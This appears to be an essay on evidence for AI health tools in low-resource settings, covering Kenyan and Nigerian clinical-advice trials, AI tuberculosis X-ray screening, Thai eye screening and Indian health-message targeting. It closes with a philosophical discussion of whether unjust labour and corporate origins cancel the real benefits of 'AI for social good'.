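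The adjusted figure is the better one to use, but it depends on a statistical model as well as on the count. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but they are not independent, because the method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average across all 16. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), an NPR report on the trial, describes "a 23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant. Listeners would be unlikely to infer from this that the AI group had eight more failures than the other group.

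### Better plans and few tests

The trial did repeat the earlier finding about notes. In the 2,000 visits the six physicians reviewed, the odds that an officer had recorded an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher with the tool, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. The physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92%, and somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate in 4%.

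Officers fully followed only about 20% of these red alerts, partly followed 57% and ignored 23%. The physicians thought the officer's choice was justified in 28% of cases. Much of the advice was therefore lost at the second step, when officers decided whether to follow it. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she found the recommendations helpful about half the time and that the rest were seldom wrong.

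Agweyu and colleagues also counted particular actions for a few common conditions and did not find the same advantage there. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of adults, compared with 5.5% for officers without it. Those with the tool started treatment for 23 of the 132 people they diagnosed, and those without it for 36 of 153. Neither difference was statistically significant. Officers with the tool prescribed antibiotics to 76% of patients with a fever, and those without it to 79%.

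Diabetes testing shows most clearly how limited advice is on its own. Officers with the tool classed 1,447 patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes and tested 74 of them (5.1%). Officers without it classed 1,578 as at risk and tested 92 (5.8%). Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why so few were tested. Perhaps the patients could not afford the test, or the officers were in a hurry or thought the risk too slight to act on. Better advice might change an officer's mind about the risk, but it would not make a test cheaper or a queue shorter. Penda's clinics have laboratories and fairly reliable supplies, while a rural public clinic may have no test to offer.

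### Two groups of doctors in Kano

A study in northern Nigeria suggests that reviewers who read only notes may overestimate how much AI advice helps. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) worked with 21 community health workers at two private clinics in Kano. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a care plan, received feedback from a language model and revised the plan. A physician at the clinic then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without being told which was which. Academic physicians also judged the plans for 59 patients, using only the written records.

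The academic physicians found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 48% of the revised ones. The physicians who had met those 59 patients saw no significant improvement in the revised plans. Over the larger sample, these physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and 63% of the revised ones. The health workers reported after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care.

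Laboratory tests did not support their enthusiasm. With the model's feedback, health workers ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests but more unnecessary tests for anaemia and urinary infections, and detected no more cases of any of the three. They followed about a third of the model's recommendations, and were only slightly better than chance at picking the ones that brought their plans closer to the physician's. In Kano, the clinician's final say gave very little protection against bad advice, though defenders of such tools often cite it as a safeguard.

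The academic physicians may have been right. They had more training, and much of the disagreement concerned patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, whose long-term risks the clinic's physicians may have underestimated. The study used a better process measure than notes alone, and most of the benefit disappeared under that measure. It did not measure recovery, because every patient received the physician's treatment and none received the AI-assisted plan.

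### What 4 cents buys

In the Kenyan trial, the model's fees came to about 4 US cents a patient, or $40 for 1,000 patients. The researchers' best estimate is that the tool would prevent five treatment failures among those 1,000, at a cost of $8 each. That would be cheap if the estimate were right, but the interval around it runs from 13 fewer failures to one more. At 13 fewer, each failure averted would cost about $3. The $40 would prevent no failures if the true effect is zero, and patients would be slightly worse off if it is one more failure per 1,000.

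The fee is only part of the cost. Penda needed computers, an electronic record system and engineers, and its managers had to persuade officers to use the tool. In Korom and colleagues' study, officers who could see the red warnings at first left about as many unresolved as officers who could not. Penda then appointed enthusiasts at each clinic, coached the officers and showed them how they compared with their peers, and the share of visits with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%. Visits in that study were about 3.4 minutes longer with the tool. An average increase of that size would add 57 hours of clinicians' time per 1,000 visits, though in the later trial the median visit lasted 11 minutes in both groups. If the total cost were $1 a patient, averting one failure would cost $200.

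The tool may also save money. Spending on antibiotics was 15 cents a patient lower with the tool, which more than covers the fee. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, so it needs confirmation, but if the saving held up, a clinic might reasonably use the tool for this reason alone.

Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. This was optimistic, and the trial could not distinguish a modest benefit from none. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The published report gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for rare events such as death and admission to hospital. Treatment failure may require fewer patients, roughly 40,000 to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%, according to a standard calculation using the trial's own assumptions. Penda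 handles about 400,000 visits a year, so it has enough patients. But asking for their consent and telephoning them all afterwards is expensive, and those responsible for the trial decided not to extend it.

The Gates Foundation, which is also working with OpenAI to bring AI to African clinics, funded the trial, and PATH, a global health charity, sponsored it. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice, and two authors hold stock options in Penda. Mateen is PATH's chief AI officer and is working to introduce the tool in other countries. According to the published report, neither the foundation nor OpenAI had any role in the design or analysis. People with these interests had little reason to play down a benefit, which makes their main result more believable. Their reassurance about safety deserves more caution. They call the tool safe in the summary but concede in the discussion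 that the trial was too small to detect rare serious harms.

### What defenders and critics can fairly claim

Defenders can say that nearly 5,000 patients saw an officer who used the tool and that the investigators attributed none of the trial's six deaths or 27 hospital admissions to it. They can also say that a small benefit remains quite possible. Five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean 2,000 fewer a year at Penda, and a much larger reduction across a country. Some patients have probably benefited. Njeri described a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose whom she would have sent home with a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital defect. Few parents would want that alert switched off, though one case doesn't show how often the tool helps or misleads.

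The trial has not yet shown that AI advice makes primary care patients better. Mateen himself called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. The trial also does not refute the impossibility claim, because that would take a programme with a demonstrated benefit.

Critics can cite the trial as good support for the view that the shortage of doctors, tests and money limits what software can do. They can also point out that Kenya's medical device regulator decided the tool was outside its remit, so nobody had to prove a benefit before the tool was used in patients' care. But although the trial found no clear benefit, it also found no harm, and it does not support the claim that the tool deepened injustice among Penda's patients.

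Both sides should pay more attention to what the AI is compared with. In 2019 and 2020 Penda introduced a non-AI system of fixed rules that reminded officers how to handle some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that, together with other improvements, it raised adherence to guidelines from the national level of 40% to over 90% within a year. Adherence is also a process measure, though, and the rules covered far fewer conditions than the model does. Abaluck and colleagues cite a large randomised trial by Okeke (2023), in which adding one doctor to a public clinic in Nigeria improved both the quality of care and patients' outcomes. A doctor costs far more than the model's 4 cents a visit, but a government choosing between them would at least have evidence that the doctor improves outcomes.

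Newer models are stronger than GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues expect later versions to reason better. Better reasoning may matter in Kano, where the model's suggestions about tests and prescriptions moved plans away from the physician's about as often as towards them. In Nairobi, the physicians already approved of most of the advice, and a better model would still depend on officers to act on its advice and on clinics to carry out the tests.

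More recent studies in the region have not yet settled whether AI advice improves patients' outcomes. *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers that health workers in Nigeria gave with and without ChatGPT-3.5, which is again a process measure. *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols* (Kuria, Kamau and colleagues, 2026) tested a tool for newborn care in two public facilities in Kenya. It is a useful addition to the evidence from private clinics, but it was an early-stage evaluation, and it would take a much larger trial to find out whether fewer babies die.

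## AI screening and health messages where staff are scarce

Penda's patients saw a clinician, but some health programmes use AI because there is no specialist to do the work. Software that reads chest X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) is one of the most widely used examples. In Michigan Public's *AI steps in to detect the world's deadliest infectious disease*, a 2025 NPR report, Lucica Ditiu of the Stop TB Partnership said that some countries have fewer than five radiologists, always in the capital. By then, more than 80 low- and middle-income countries were using AI to screen for TB. The Global Fund, which finances programmes against AIDS, TB and malaria, had put close to $200 million into it over four years.

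### From X-ray to treatment

Developers train the software on X-rays labelled according to whether the person had TB. It then scores each new image by how closely it resembles TB, and may colour the suspicious areas. Anyone who scores above a threshold gives a sample of sputum (mucus coughed up from the lungs). A laboratory test such as Xpert checks the sample for the bacterium's DNA, and people who test positive start a course of antibiotics that usually lasts six months. The software's training target, whether a person had TB, is much closer to illness than hospital costs, the target in the system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied.

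The sputum test is necessary because old scars and other lung diseases can look like TB on an X-ray. Michigan Public describes a mother in Mali who learned within seconds that she was "positive for TB", but the technician still sent her sputum to a laboratory for confirmation. His organisation, ARCAD Santé PLUS, says the software has halved the number of samples it needs by ruling out people whose X-rays show no sign of disease.

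In a programme in Delhi's slums, health workers X-rayed 168,568 residents in nine months and the software flagged 18,377 of them, according to The Pioneer's *AI chest x-ray screening flags 18,000, confirms 877 TB cases* (2026). Of those flagged, 16,866 completed a sputum test, which confirmed TB in 877, and the other 1,511 did not complete one. If TB was as common among them as among those tested, the programme missed nearly 80 cases that the software had flagged.

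The programme's managers also have to choose the threshold. These invented figures are for 10,000 adults, 50 of whom have TB:

| Threshold | People with TB flagged | People with TB missed | Others flagged | Sputum tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 15 | 500 | 535 |
| Middle | 45 | 5 | 2,000 | 2,045 |
| Low | 48 | 2 | 4,000 | 4,048 |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle finds ten more people with TB and requires 1,510 more tests, or 151 for each extra case. Lowering it from middle to low finds only three more and requires about 670 tests for each. At $10 a test, each extra case costs about $1,500 in the first step and $6,700 in the second. A clinic with few tests might reasonably choose the high threshold, but ten more of its patients with TB would go home untreated than if it had set the same software to the middle threshold.

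Programmes seldom find out whom they missed, because people who score below the software's threshold usally give no sputum for testing. Erwin John Carpio, a radiologist in the Philippines, told NPR that models "fail silently" and that their performance can drift over time. Projects backed by the Global Fund have outside experts check the results, but this requires specialists, whose shortage was the reason for using the software.

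### The trial in Malawi

*Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough* (MacPherson, Webb and colleagues, 2021) reports PROSPECT, a randomised trial at a busy public clinic in Blantyre. The trial assigned 1,462 adults with a cough to three groups. The first received the clinic's usual care. The second was also offered HIV testing and help starting treatment, since HIV makes TB more likely. The third received the same offer and a chest X-ray scored by software, followed by an Xpert test if the score was 45 or more.

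| | Usual care | HIV testing | HIV testing and X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 473 | 492 | 497 |
| Started TB treatment within 56 days | 5 | 8 | 15 |
| Median days to treatment, among those treated | 11 | 6 | 1 |
| Started treatment the same day | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Undiagnosed or untreated TB found at day 56 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Known deaths by day 56 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Extra cost per person | – | $3.58 | $19.92 |

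People in the third group started TB treatment at 2.86 times the rate of those receiving usual care (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 7.87). A patient who starts on the day of the visit doesn't have to find bus fare to come back, and has less time to infect other people. But the 2.86 ratio combines the effects of HIV testing and the X-ray. Comparing the second and third groups isolates the effect of the X-ray. That ratio was 1.89 (95% confidence interval 0.80 to 4.46), so chance could explain the difference.

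The trial was too small to show whether screening saved lives, because so few participants had TB. MacPherson and colleagues had expected 17% of participants to start TB treatment, but only 1% to 3% did, perhaps because Blantyre's HIV and TB programmes had already reduced the disease. If screening had found cases that usual care missed, fewer people in the screening group than in the usual-care group should have had undiagnosed TB at the end. Each group had two, though this may be due to chance.

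The software did little to reduce the laboratory's work, because 68% of the people X-rayed scored above the threshold. A higher threshold would have required fewer tests, but nobody knows how many cases it would have missed, because the researchers did not collect sputum at the first visit from people who scored below 45.

The X-ray group cost about $16 more per person than HIV testing alone. The full package cost about $4,620 for each extra year of healthy life, far above the trial's highest limit of $1,200, while HIV testing alone cost about $900. The calculation covers only eight weeks, but a patient cured of TB may live for decades. It is therefore good evidence that HIV testing alone was better value in the short run, but little guide to the lifetime value of finding TB.

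### Screening people at home

Clinic screening misses people who never come to a clinic. For *Community-based tuberculosis screening with computer-aided detection technology* (2026), Reither, Vanobberghen and colleagues took X-ray machines to villages in Lesotho and neighbourhoods in South Africa and screened 20,023 adults, with or without symptoms. They wanted to know whether a cheap blood test for C-reactive protein, which rises with infection and inflammation, could reduce the number of expensive sputum tests without missing cases.

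The researchers applied two sets of rules to each participant. Under the first, anyone whose X-ray scored above a threshold needed a sputum test. The second had a lower and a higher threshold. People who scored between them had the blood test and needed a sputum test only if its result was raised, while people above the higher threshold went straight to the sputum test. Because the researchers applied both sets to the same people, differences between two groups of villages could not distort the comparison.

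Among participants with complete data, the two approaches found 73 people with TB between them. The software alone found 69, and the software combined with the blood test found 60, a difference of 12.3 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 23.0). Reither and colleagues had decided beforehand to accept the blood test only if they could rule out a loss of more than ten points, and they could not.

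The combination also cost more, at $7,486 for each case found compared with $5,454 for the software alone. This was because it took more than 6,600 blood tests to reduce the number of people who needed a sputum test from about 4,500 to 2,800. The researchers concluded that the blood test offered no advantage, and that software alone could be an effective and affordable way to screen where TB is common.

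The first part of that conclusion is well supported, but the second depends on what else the money could buy. Giving everyone a sputum test would have found more cases, at an estimated $6,961 each, so the software saves about a fifth of the cost per case but misses some people. The uncertainty ranges for the two costs overlap. The trial did not compare the software with a radiologist, and since every participant was screened, it could not show what would have happened without screening.

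Two of its other findings favour screening at home. By day 56 the teams had confirmed TB in 100 people, and 46 of them had none of the four main symptoms, so a nurse who asked about coughs and fevers would probably have missed them. Of the 78 people with a definite positive result at the first visit, 70 were taking TB medicine by day 56. But more than a third of adults in the households were out when the teams visited. Just over half of those absent were men, who made up 38% of the people screened, although men tend to have more TB than women. Evening or weekend visits might reach more of them than better software would.

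The results also show why a threshold set in one country can't be used in another without adjustment. The two sites used different X-ray machines, which affected the scores. Even with separate thresholds, the software flagged 9% of people in South Africa for a sputum test and 30% in Lesotho.

### Deaths and transmission

Neither trial shows that AI screening reduces deaths or the spread of TB. Peter Sands, head of the Global Fund, told NPR that the world has become substantially better at finding people with TB since the World Health Organization (WHO) endorsed the software in 2021. But clinics were also recovering from the Covid-19 pandemic in those years. TB deaths fell by 35% between 2015 and 2025, to about 1.13 million (Shetty, 2026, *Global Tuberculosis Burden Declining, But Five Years Behind Schedule*), but many things other than software contributed.

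There is better evidence that looking for cases can reduce TB. *Community-wide Screening for Tuberculosis in a High-Prevalence Setting* (Marks and colleagues, 2019) reports a trial in Vietnam in which teams offered adults in randomly chosen communities a sputum test every year for three years. In the fourth year, TB was 44% less common there than in the comparison communities. The teams used no AI, so the trial supports community screening but doesn't show that screening with software would achieve the same. A programme that screens only once, or misses more cases, might achieve much less.

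In *Potential health impacts and costs of active case finding*, Sun Kim and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to estimate that searching all of Blantyre for cases would add an average of 3.3 years to the life of a person with TB. Each year of healthy life saved would cost about $700, or $400 if teams concentrated on the neighbourhoods with the most infection. Both figures are above what Malawi can normally afford. The estimates are for case-finding in general and depend on uncertain assumptions about where TB is most common.

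### Eye scans in Thailand and phone calls in India

Google developed software to detect diabetic retinopathy, eye damage from diabetes that can cause blindness. In Thai clinics, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist, who could take up to ten weeks to reply. The software could give a result in minutes. Beede and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System*, studied its use in 11 clinics and found that it rejected 21% of the first 1,838 images as too poor to grade. Many nurses were taking photographs in rooms that were not dark enough. When the software rejected an image, the clinic had to refer the patient to a specialist even if the nurse saw nothing wrong, which could mean a long journey and a day off work. Slow internet connections also kept patients waiting.

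Later results were better. Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, tested the system on more than 7,600 patients at nine Thai primary care sites. It detected 91% of cases that threatened sight, compared with 85% for the retina specialists who read the images. The early failure therefore did not predict how well the software could work once clinics had adapted to it. But the study measured detection, and patients keep their sight only if they reach a specialist who can treat them.

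The Indian charity ARMMAN sends free recorded health messages by phone to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and the charity has too few staff to call them all. ARMMAN and Google's researchers built a model that estimates how much a call from a health worker would change each woman's listening. The model ranks the women by this estimate instead of by their risk of dropping out.

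Mate and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, compared ways of choosing which of 23,003 women to call over seven weeks. The model's choices reduced the fall in listening to health messages by about 30%. The study did not measure whether the mothers or babies were healthier. A later study, *Beyond Listenership* (Dasgupta and colleagues, 2025), found that women the model had selected for calls knew more about health and were more likely to take iron or calcium supplements after giving birth. These changes are useful, but they do not show that fewer mothers became anaemic or fewer babies fell ill.

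The Thai and Indian results fit a wider pattern. Rethink Priorities' *AI for Health*, a review for a philanthropic funder, made rough estimates for several kinds of health tool. It found that diagnostic tools gained most of their value by letting clinics see more patients, and less by being more accurate. Tools that try to change patients' behaviour had modest effects that tended to fade. According to the review, AI also usually comes with equipment and training, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit is due to the AI. In Malawi, for example, the software would have been of very little use without the X-ray machine, the radiographers and the on-site sputum test.

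### Why people get ill in the first place

The sociologist Cheryl Holzmeyer's objections would apply even if all these tools worked. Like Magalhães and Couldry, she argues that AI-for-social-good projects often treat social problems as a shortage of data, and that the companies behind many of them stand to profit. She also thinks these projects give people a distorted idea of how societies change and may hide the more routine uses of AI that increase inequality.

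Her argument uses a distinction between "upstream" and "downstream" health measures. Downstream measures treat the sick, while upstream ones change the laws, wages and living conditions that make them sick. The terms come from a story, usually credited to the sociologist Irving Zola and retold in *Integrating Social Care into Healthcare*, about a man so busy pulling drowning people out of a river that he has no time to find out why they are falling in. John McKinlay, who developed the idea for public health, thought that people who kept fighting only downstream were "doomed to frustration", according to *Medical-Legal Partnerships Reinvigorate Systems Lawyering Using an Upstream Approach*.

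TB supports Holzmeyer's argument well. Undernutrition is one of its main causes, and poverty contributes to it. An X-ray can detect TB but can't relieve either problem. Smith (2026) notes in *WHO report* that the costs patients' households face are a major barrier to diagnosis and treatment. Yet among the 30 countries with the most TB, the share of people with any social protection ranges from 3.1% in Uganda to 94% in Mongolia, and it is below 50% in 19 of them, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Global gains in tuberculosis response endangered by funding challenges*.

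Food can prevent some of this illness. *Nutritional supplementation to prevent tuberculosis incidence* (Bhargava et al., 2023) reports a randomised trial in the Indian state of Jharkhand that gave monthly food rations to the families of people with TB. These families developed about 39% fewer cases than families who did not receive rations. This is stronger evidence of a health benefit than either X-ray trial provides. It also weakens an excuse for neglecting social conditions, which is that they are too vague or change too slowly for anyone to measure the result.

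But food parcels don't end poverty, so a strict critic might call them downstream too. Researchers use the word "upstream" loosely. *Framing action to reduce health inequalities*, a review of the metaphor, found that they apply it to measures as different as regulating industry and raising the minimum wage. A health ministry could pay for food, but it usually can't set wages.

The obvious reply to Holzmeyer is that people who are already ill need treatment now, whatever made them ill, and that a country can treat them while it reduces poverty. The river story also fits TB badly, because each person who is cured stops infecting others, so treatment prevents new cases too. Illness also makes families poorer, so finding a case early may protect a household's income. These points are a good answer to the claim that screening is pointless, but Holzmeyer is more concerned with what such projects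 lead people to ignore, and that requires a different answer.

### When treatment competes with prevention

Money for screening and money for social reform often come from different sources. If Google had not paid for its work in Thai clinics, it would probably not have spent the same money on Thai pensions. Such a project takes little from reform unless it also draws attention away from it, for instance by letting a minister announce new machines instead of a housing plan. That could well happen, but Holzmeyer's argument needs examples of reforms that stalled for this reason, or a comparison of governments with and without such projects.

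AI competes more directly with other needs within a health budget. Fiske argues that spending on AI where clinics lack basic staff and equipment risks misallocating resources and could do more harm than good. Training health workers in Lesotho may be an example of a competing use for the money. In 2024 and 2025 the country's TB programme trained them to recognise and treat TB in children, and the number of children reported with the disease rose from 350 to 546, according to The Global Fund's *The TB Quarterly Update* (2026). Total reported cases rose by only about 5%, so better reporting in general is unlikely to explain the whole increase, though there was no comparison group. The training reached five of the country's ten districts and then stalled, partly for lack of money.

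The same publication lists X-ray screening with AI among the Global Fund's priorities for its next round of grants. Software and staff training compete for the same kind of grant, so a country should compare them before it buys software. The publication doesn't say that spending on software kept Lesotho from training staff in the other five districts, and good screening needs trained staff anyway. The Global Fund does make this kind of comparison for mass X-ray camps for the general population, which it ranks as a lower priority, especially where they have found fewer cases than expected.

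Cheaper tests may also reduce the software's value, much of which comes from avoiding expensive sputum tests. In March 2026, WHO recommended new TB tests that staff can use close to the patient, and tongue swabs as an easier way to take a sample (WHO, 2026). If swab tests become cheap enough to offer everyone, the software will save less money, and a programme that has just bought X-ray machines may regret it. The machines would still be useful for other lung diseases and for people whom the swabs miss.

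Cuts in aid make all these choices harder. Shetty reports that the world spent $6.6 billion on TB in 2025, 30% of the annual target for 2027. WHO found no clear damage to TB services that year, but it fears that continued cuts could reverse the recent gains. According to models cited in ContagionLive's *WHO marks progress against TB in face of funding cuts*, continued cuts could cause up to two million extra deaths between 2025 and 2035.

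A health ministry with less money might favour the software because it saves on tests and specialists. That would be sensible only if the ministry also protected the rest of the health system. Regina Barzilay, a computer scientist at MIT who built a TB model for a hospital in Sri Lanka for less than $50,000, told NPR that her big remaining question was whether everyone who gets a diagnosis will get care. If a country kept its X-ray machines but ran short of antibiotics, it would diagnose people with a curable disease and send them home untreated, where they could infect their families.

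## Whether unjust origins cancel a real benefit

In the screening trial in Lesotho and South Africa, most of the people with a definite diagnosis received the antibiotics. Supporters of the impossibility claim have to explain why this isn't real social good. Nothing about the patients' health is a reason to deny it, so they usually point to how companies made the technology.

Birhane does not set out the argument step by step, but her interview contains most of its parts, and she calls the whole effort "a bit of an oxymoron". As a formal argument, it might run like this:

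1. Companies build AI systems from records of unequal societies and with badly paid labour, and the largest of them profit from war and environmental damage.
2. AI-for-social-good programmes run on these systems.
3. Nothing that people build on injustice can do real good.
4. Therefore, AI for social good cannot do real good.

Steps 1 and 2 describe many programmes fairly, though there are exceptions, such as a university that trains a small model on its own computers. A defender can accept both steps and still ask why they should stop a patient from recovering. Only step 3, which might be called the inheritance premise, connects a tool's origin to its results.

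### Why a bad origin is not enough

Suppose a colonial government used forced labour to build a hospital that is still open. A surgeon there sets a child's broken leg, and it heals as well as it would have anywhere else. The child's recovery doesn't reduce any money the state may owe the labourers' families, but it is still a real benefit to the child.

Birhane's image of a palace built with rotting wood makes the inheritance premise look stronger than it is. Rotting wood weakens the whole building, and some injustices do weaken software in the same way. The hospital system that Obermeyer and colleagues studied overlooked sick Black patients because its training data recorded years of unequal spending. But low pay is different, because a correct outline of the shadow on a lung is equally useful for training whether or not the worker who drew it was underpaid. The image is a good reason to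 check each programme for inherited faults, but it can't show in advance that every programme has them.

Defining real good as the removal of unjust structures would not fix the premise. A tool made by well-paid workers at a blameless company would usually not remove those structures either, so the facts about origins in steps 1 and 2 would no longer matter to the argument.

### Three stronger versions

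Critics have a stronger case if they make a claim about causes instead of assuming that a benefit inherits the injustice of its origins. They could argue that the benefit depends on the injustice continuing, that it strengthens the people responsible, or that it blocks a better remedy. In each case, they accept that the patient recovered but argue that something else outweighs the recovery or could have achieved more.

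Dependence is the easiest to test, because it is often a question of cost. In *Responsibility and Global Justice*, an essay on sweatshops, Young (2005) notes that garment workers' wages are often under 6% of the retail price. That is less than $1.20 on a $20 shirt, so if shops passed on only the extra cost, doubling the wages would raise the price to at most $21.20, and shoppers could still buy the shirt. Similar arithmetic applies to a farming charity that pays people five cents a photograph to label 50,000 photographs of diseased leaves. Tripling the rate would raise the bill from $2,500 to $7,500, or 25 cents more for each of 20,000 farmers. The farmers' benefit doesn't depend on the low pay, though the labellers still have a complaint about it. By contrast, a free health app that covers its costs by selling patients' records without their knowledge may depend on those sales, since the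 service might end without them.

Software that reads X-rays also depends on injustice in another sense, because it would be less useful if every district had a radiologist. Ambulances depend on accidents in the same way, and nobody objects to ambulances for that reason. The dependence becomes worrying only if the software's supplier has both a reason to keep radiologists scarce and some power to do so.

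Bird (2026) presents the second version, that good works strengthen the wrong people, in *Big AI is Accelerating the Metacrisis*. Bird argues that language engineers may have the public good in mind, but that their work is creating unprecedented wealth and power for a handful of people and companies while harming life on earth. This claim is about an industry and doesn't show how much any one project contributes.

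Zajko describes the third version as the "opportunity cost" of AI that preserves existing arrangements, meaning whatever better change a society gave up. A society could give up that change even if the tool's makers treated everyone well, so origins matter least in this version.

### Responsibility without blame

Even if unjust origins don't cancel a benefit, they may create duties for the people who use or provide it. Young developed her account of such duties by asking what shoppers owe to distant garment workers. She traces orders from the American retailer J.C. Penney through an importer, a Philippine exporter and a local contractor to small factories, and then to people sewing at home. Many firms near the bottom of such chains can barely stay solvent, and those at the top may never deal with the workers.

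What Young calls the liability model assigns blame or punishment to people whose voluntary and informed actions caused a harm. It applies to a factory manager who intimidates workers but not to the shopper, and it treats low pay and high unemployment as the normal background to wrongdoing. Young's social connection model adds the shared responsibility that Sandy's case illustrated. This responsibility mainly concerns the future, because the unjust process is still going on. *Iris Marion Young's "Social Connection Model" of responsibility* (2016) describes it as political rather than moral or legal: shoppers do nothing wrong when they buy a shirt, but they should join with others to change how factories treat the people who make it.

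In *Responsibility for Justice*, Young suggests four considerations for deciding what each person or organisation should do:

- Power is the influence an agent has over the process. A company that can set terms for its outsourcing firms has far more than a charity that uses the finished model.
- Privilege is what an agent gains from the process. A rich foundation can give up some of its advantage without hardship.
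- Interest is the stake an agent has in change. Young includes the victims here, because outsiders who act without them may choose the wrong reforms.
- Collective ability is the capacity to act through organisations that already exist, such as a union or a group of hospitals that buy supplies together.

A small maternal health charity has little power over an AI company, but 50 such charities using the same supplier could jointly ask it to guarantee its labellers a living income. They could also ask the Data Labelers Association in Kenya which terms matter most. Switching off the tool would probably achieve less. Young observes that campaigners against sweatshops seldom call for a factory to close, because two more are likely to open elsewhere and the workers go on suffering. Under her model, people who run AI programmes therefore have substantial responsibilities, but they don't have to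 stop the programmes.

Sharing responsibility so widely might understate the responsibility of the most powerful. In the University of Twente master's thesis *Moral Responsibility and AI Extractivism*, Sharma (2025) argues that multinational companies bear moral responsibility for the harm in AI's supply chains because they can maintain or disrupt the structures that produce it. Using the philosopher Maeve McKeown's categories, Sharma classes mining for AI as avoidable structural injustice, because years of reporting have made its harms foreseeable. Sharma classes the exploitation of AI's workers as deliberate, because powerful companies maintain it. Calling the exploitation deliberate requires evidence of intent. The Kenyan workers' allegation that companies threatened to withdraw investment unless a bill on outsourcing passed would be relevant evidence if true. Low wages alone would not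 be enough, since they could also result from firms competing for contracts.

### Benefiting from someone else's wrong

Young's model covers people who contribute to an unjust process, but a patient may gain from the process without contributing to it. Philosophers who write about benefiting from injustice ask whether an innocent beneficiary owes the victims anything.

Suppose a thief steals medicine from a pharmacist and gives it to a sick woman, who takes it without knowing where it came from. She recovers, and learning about the theft doesn't undo her recovery. Some would say that she owes the pharmacist nothing, because she did nothing wrong. Others would say that she should replace the medicine if she can afford to, because otherwise the pharmacist bears the loss. Even on the second view, her duty would be limited to what she gained and could repay without serious hardship. If she went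 back to the thief every month, knowing what he did, she would be helping him to continue stealing, and her responsibility would be much greater.

A villager whose X-ray leads to TB treatment resembles the woman on the first day. She didn't choose the software, she may be poorer than the people who labelled its images, and she can't hand back her health. The organisation that renews the contract each year, knowing about the labellers' conditions, is more like the regular customer. The supplier keeps the profit, so it has the most to return. The labellers' claim is therefore against the supplier first and the organisation second, and refusing the patient treatment would be a perverse way to satisfy it. Her recovery doesn't settle the claim either, because it does nothing to compensate a labeller with post-traumatic stress.

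It is hard to say how much the supplier should return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001), Hillel Steiner holds that exploitation occurs when one side gains more from a deal, and the other gains less, than they would have without an earlier injustice, which someone else may have committed. If an employer can pay $2 an hour only because somebody unjustly deprived the worker of other ways to earn a living, the employer exploits her. If her choices are poor for reasons that involve no injustice, the same $2 is not exploitative, even if it buys very little. Applying Steiner's account to Kenyan data workers requires estimating what they would earn if their country had had a just history, and nobody can estimate that with much confidence.

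### Help on unfair terms

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone, and it doesn't always leave that person worse off. The encyclopedia distinguishes harmful exploitation, such as sex trafficking, from mutually beneficial exploitation, in which both sides gain but the terms are unfair. Many complaints about AI for social good concern the second kind. For example, a clinic's patients may receive a useful diagnosis and unknowingly give a company the right to sell their scans in return.

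The size of the patient's gain doesn't show that the terms are fair. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a seller charges a thirsty person $1,000 for a bottle of water. If the buyer values staying alive at $1 million, the buyer gets 99.9% of the total gain, yet most people would say the seller is the exploiter. Similarly, a company may have taken unfair advantage of a patient even if its diagnosis saves her life and she gets nearly all the gain.

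Philosophers disagree about what would make the terms fair. Alan Wertheimer compares a price with what people would pay in a hypothetical competitive market, without undue pressure or unequal information. Ruth Sample and Jeremy Snyder ask whether the weaker party gains enough to meet basic needs. Most data workers in WageIndicator's survey earned at least a comparable minimum wage but not enough to live on. Their pay might pass Wertheimer's test by matching what a competitive market would offer, but it would fail the test of basic needs.

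Defenders can reply that unfair help is still better than none. The nonworseness claim, named by Wertheimer, holds that a deal that both sides accept and gain from can't be morally worse than no deal at all. Bleeding Heart Libertarians' *Exploitation, Social Justice* presents the underlying puzzle that people condemn those who exploit the vulnerable but excuse their own neglect of them, although neglect often leaves the vulnerable worse off. The article cites the economist Joan Robinson's remark that the misery of being exploited by capitalists is nothing next to that of not being exploited at all. By this reasoning, it would be odd to criticise a company that screens villagers for TB on poor terms while saying nothing about a competitor that has never helped them.

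One reply is that the competitor deserves criticism too. The blog article suggests that the puzzle may show that neglect is worse than people think, rather than that exploitation is better. If rich companies have a duty to help, a company can't excuse its unfair terms by pointing out that it could have done nothing.

Another reply is that helping unfairly and not helping are seldom the only options. Suppose a company can screen a village for $50,000 and could earn $1,000 by secretly selling the scans. If it would have screened the village anyway, the sale wasn't needed, and the company wronged the villagers even though they are better off than before. If the company needed the sale to cover the full $50,000, the defender would have a stronger case for allowing it, but the company would still have to tell the villagers, because they can't consent to terms they don't know about.

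The nonworseness claim also applies only to the people who make the deal. A patient and a clinic may both gain from a tool whose electricity or water use harms a neighbourhood whose residents never agreed to it.

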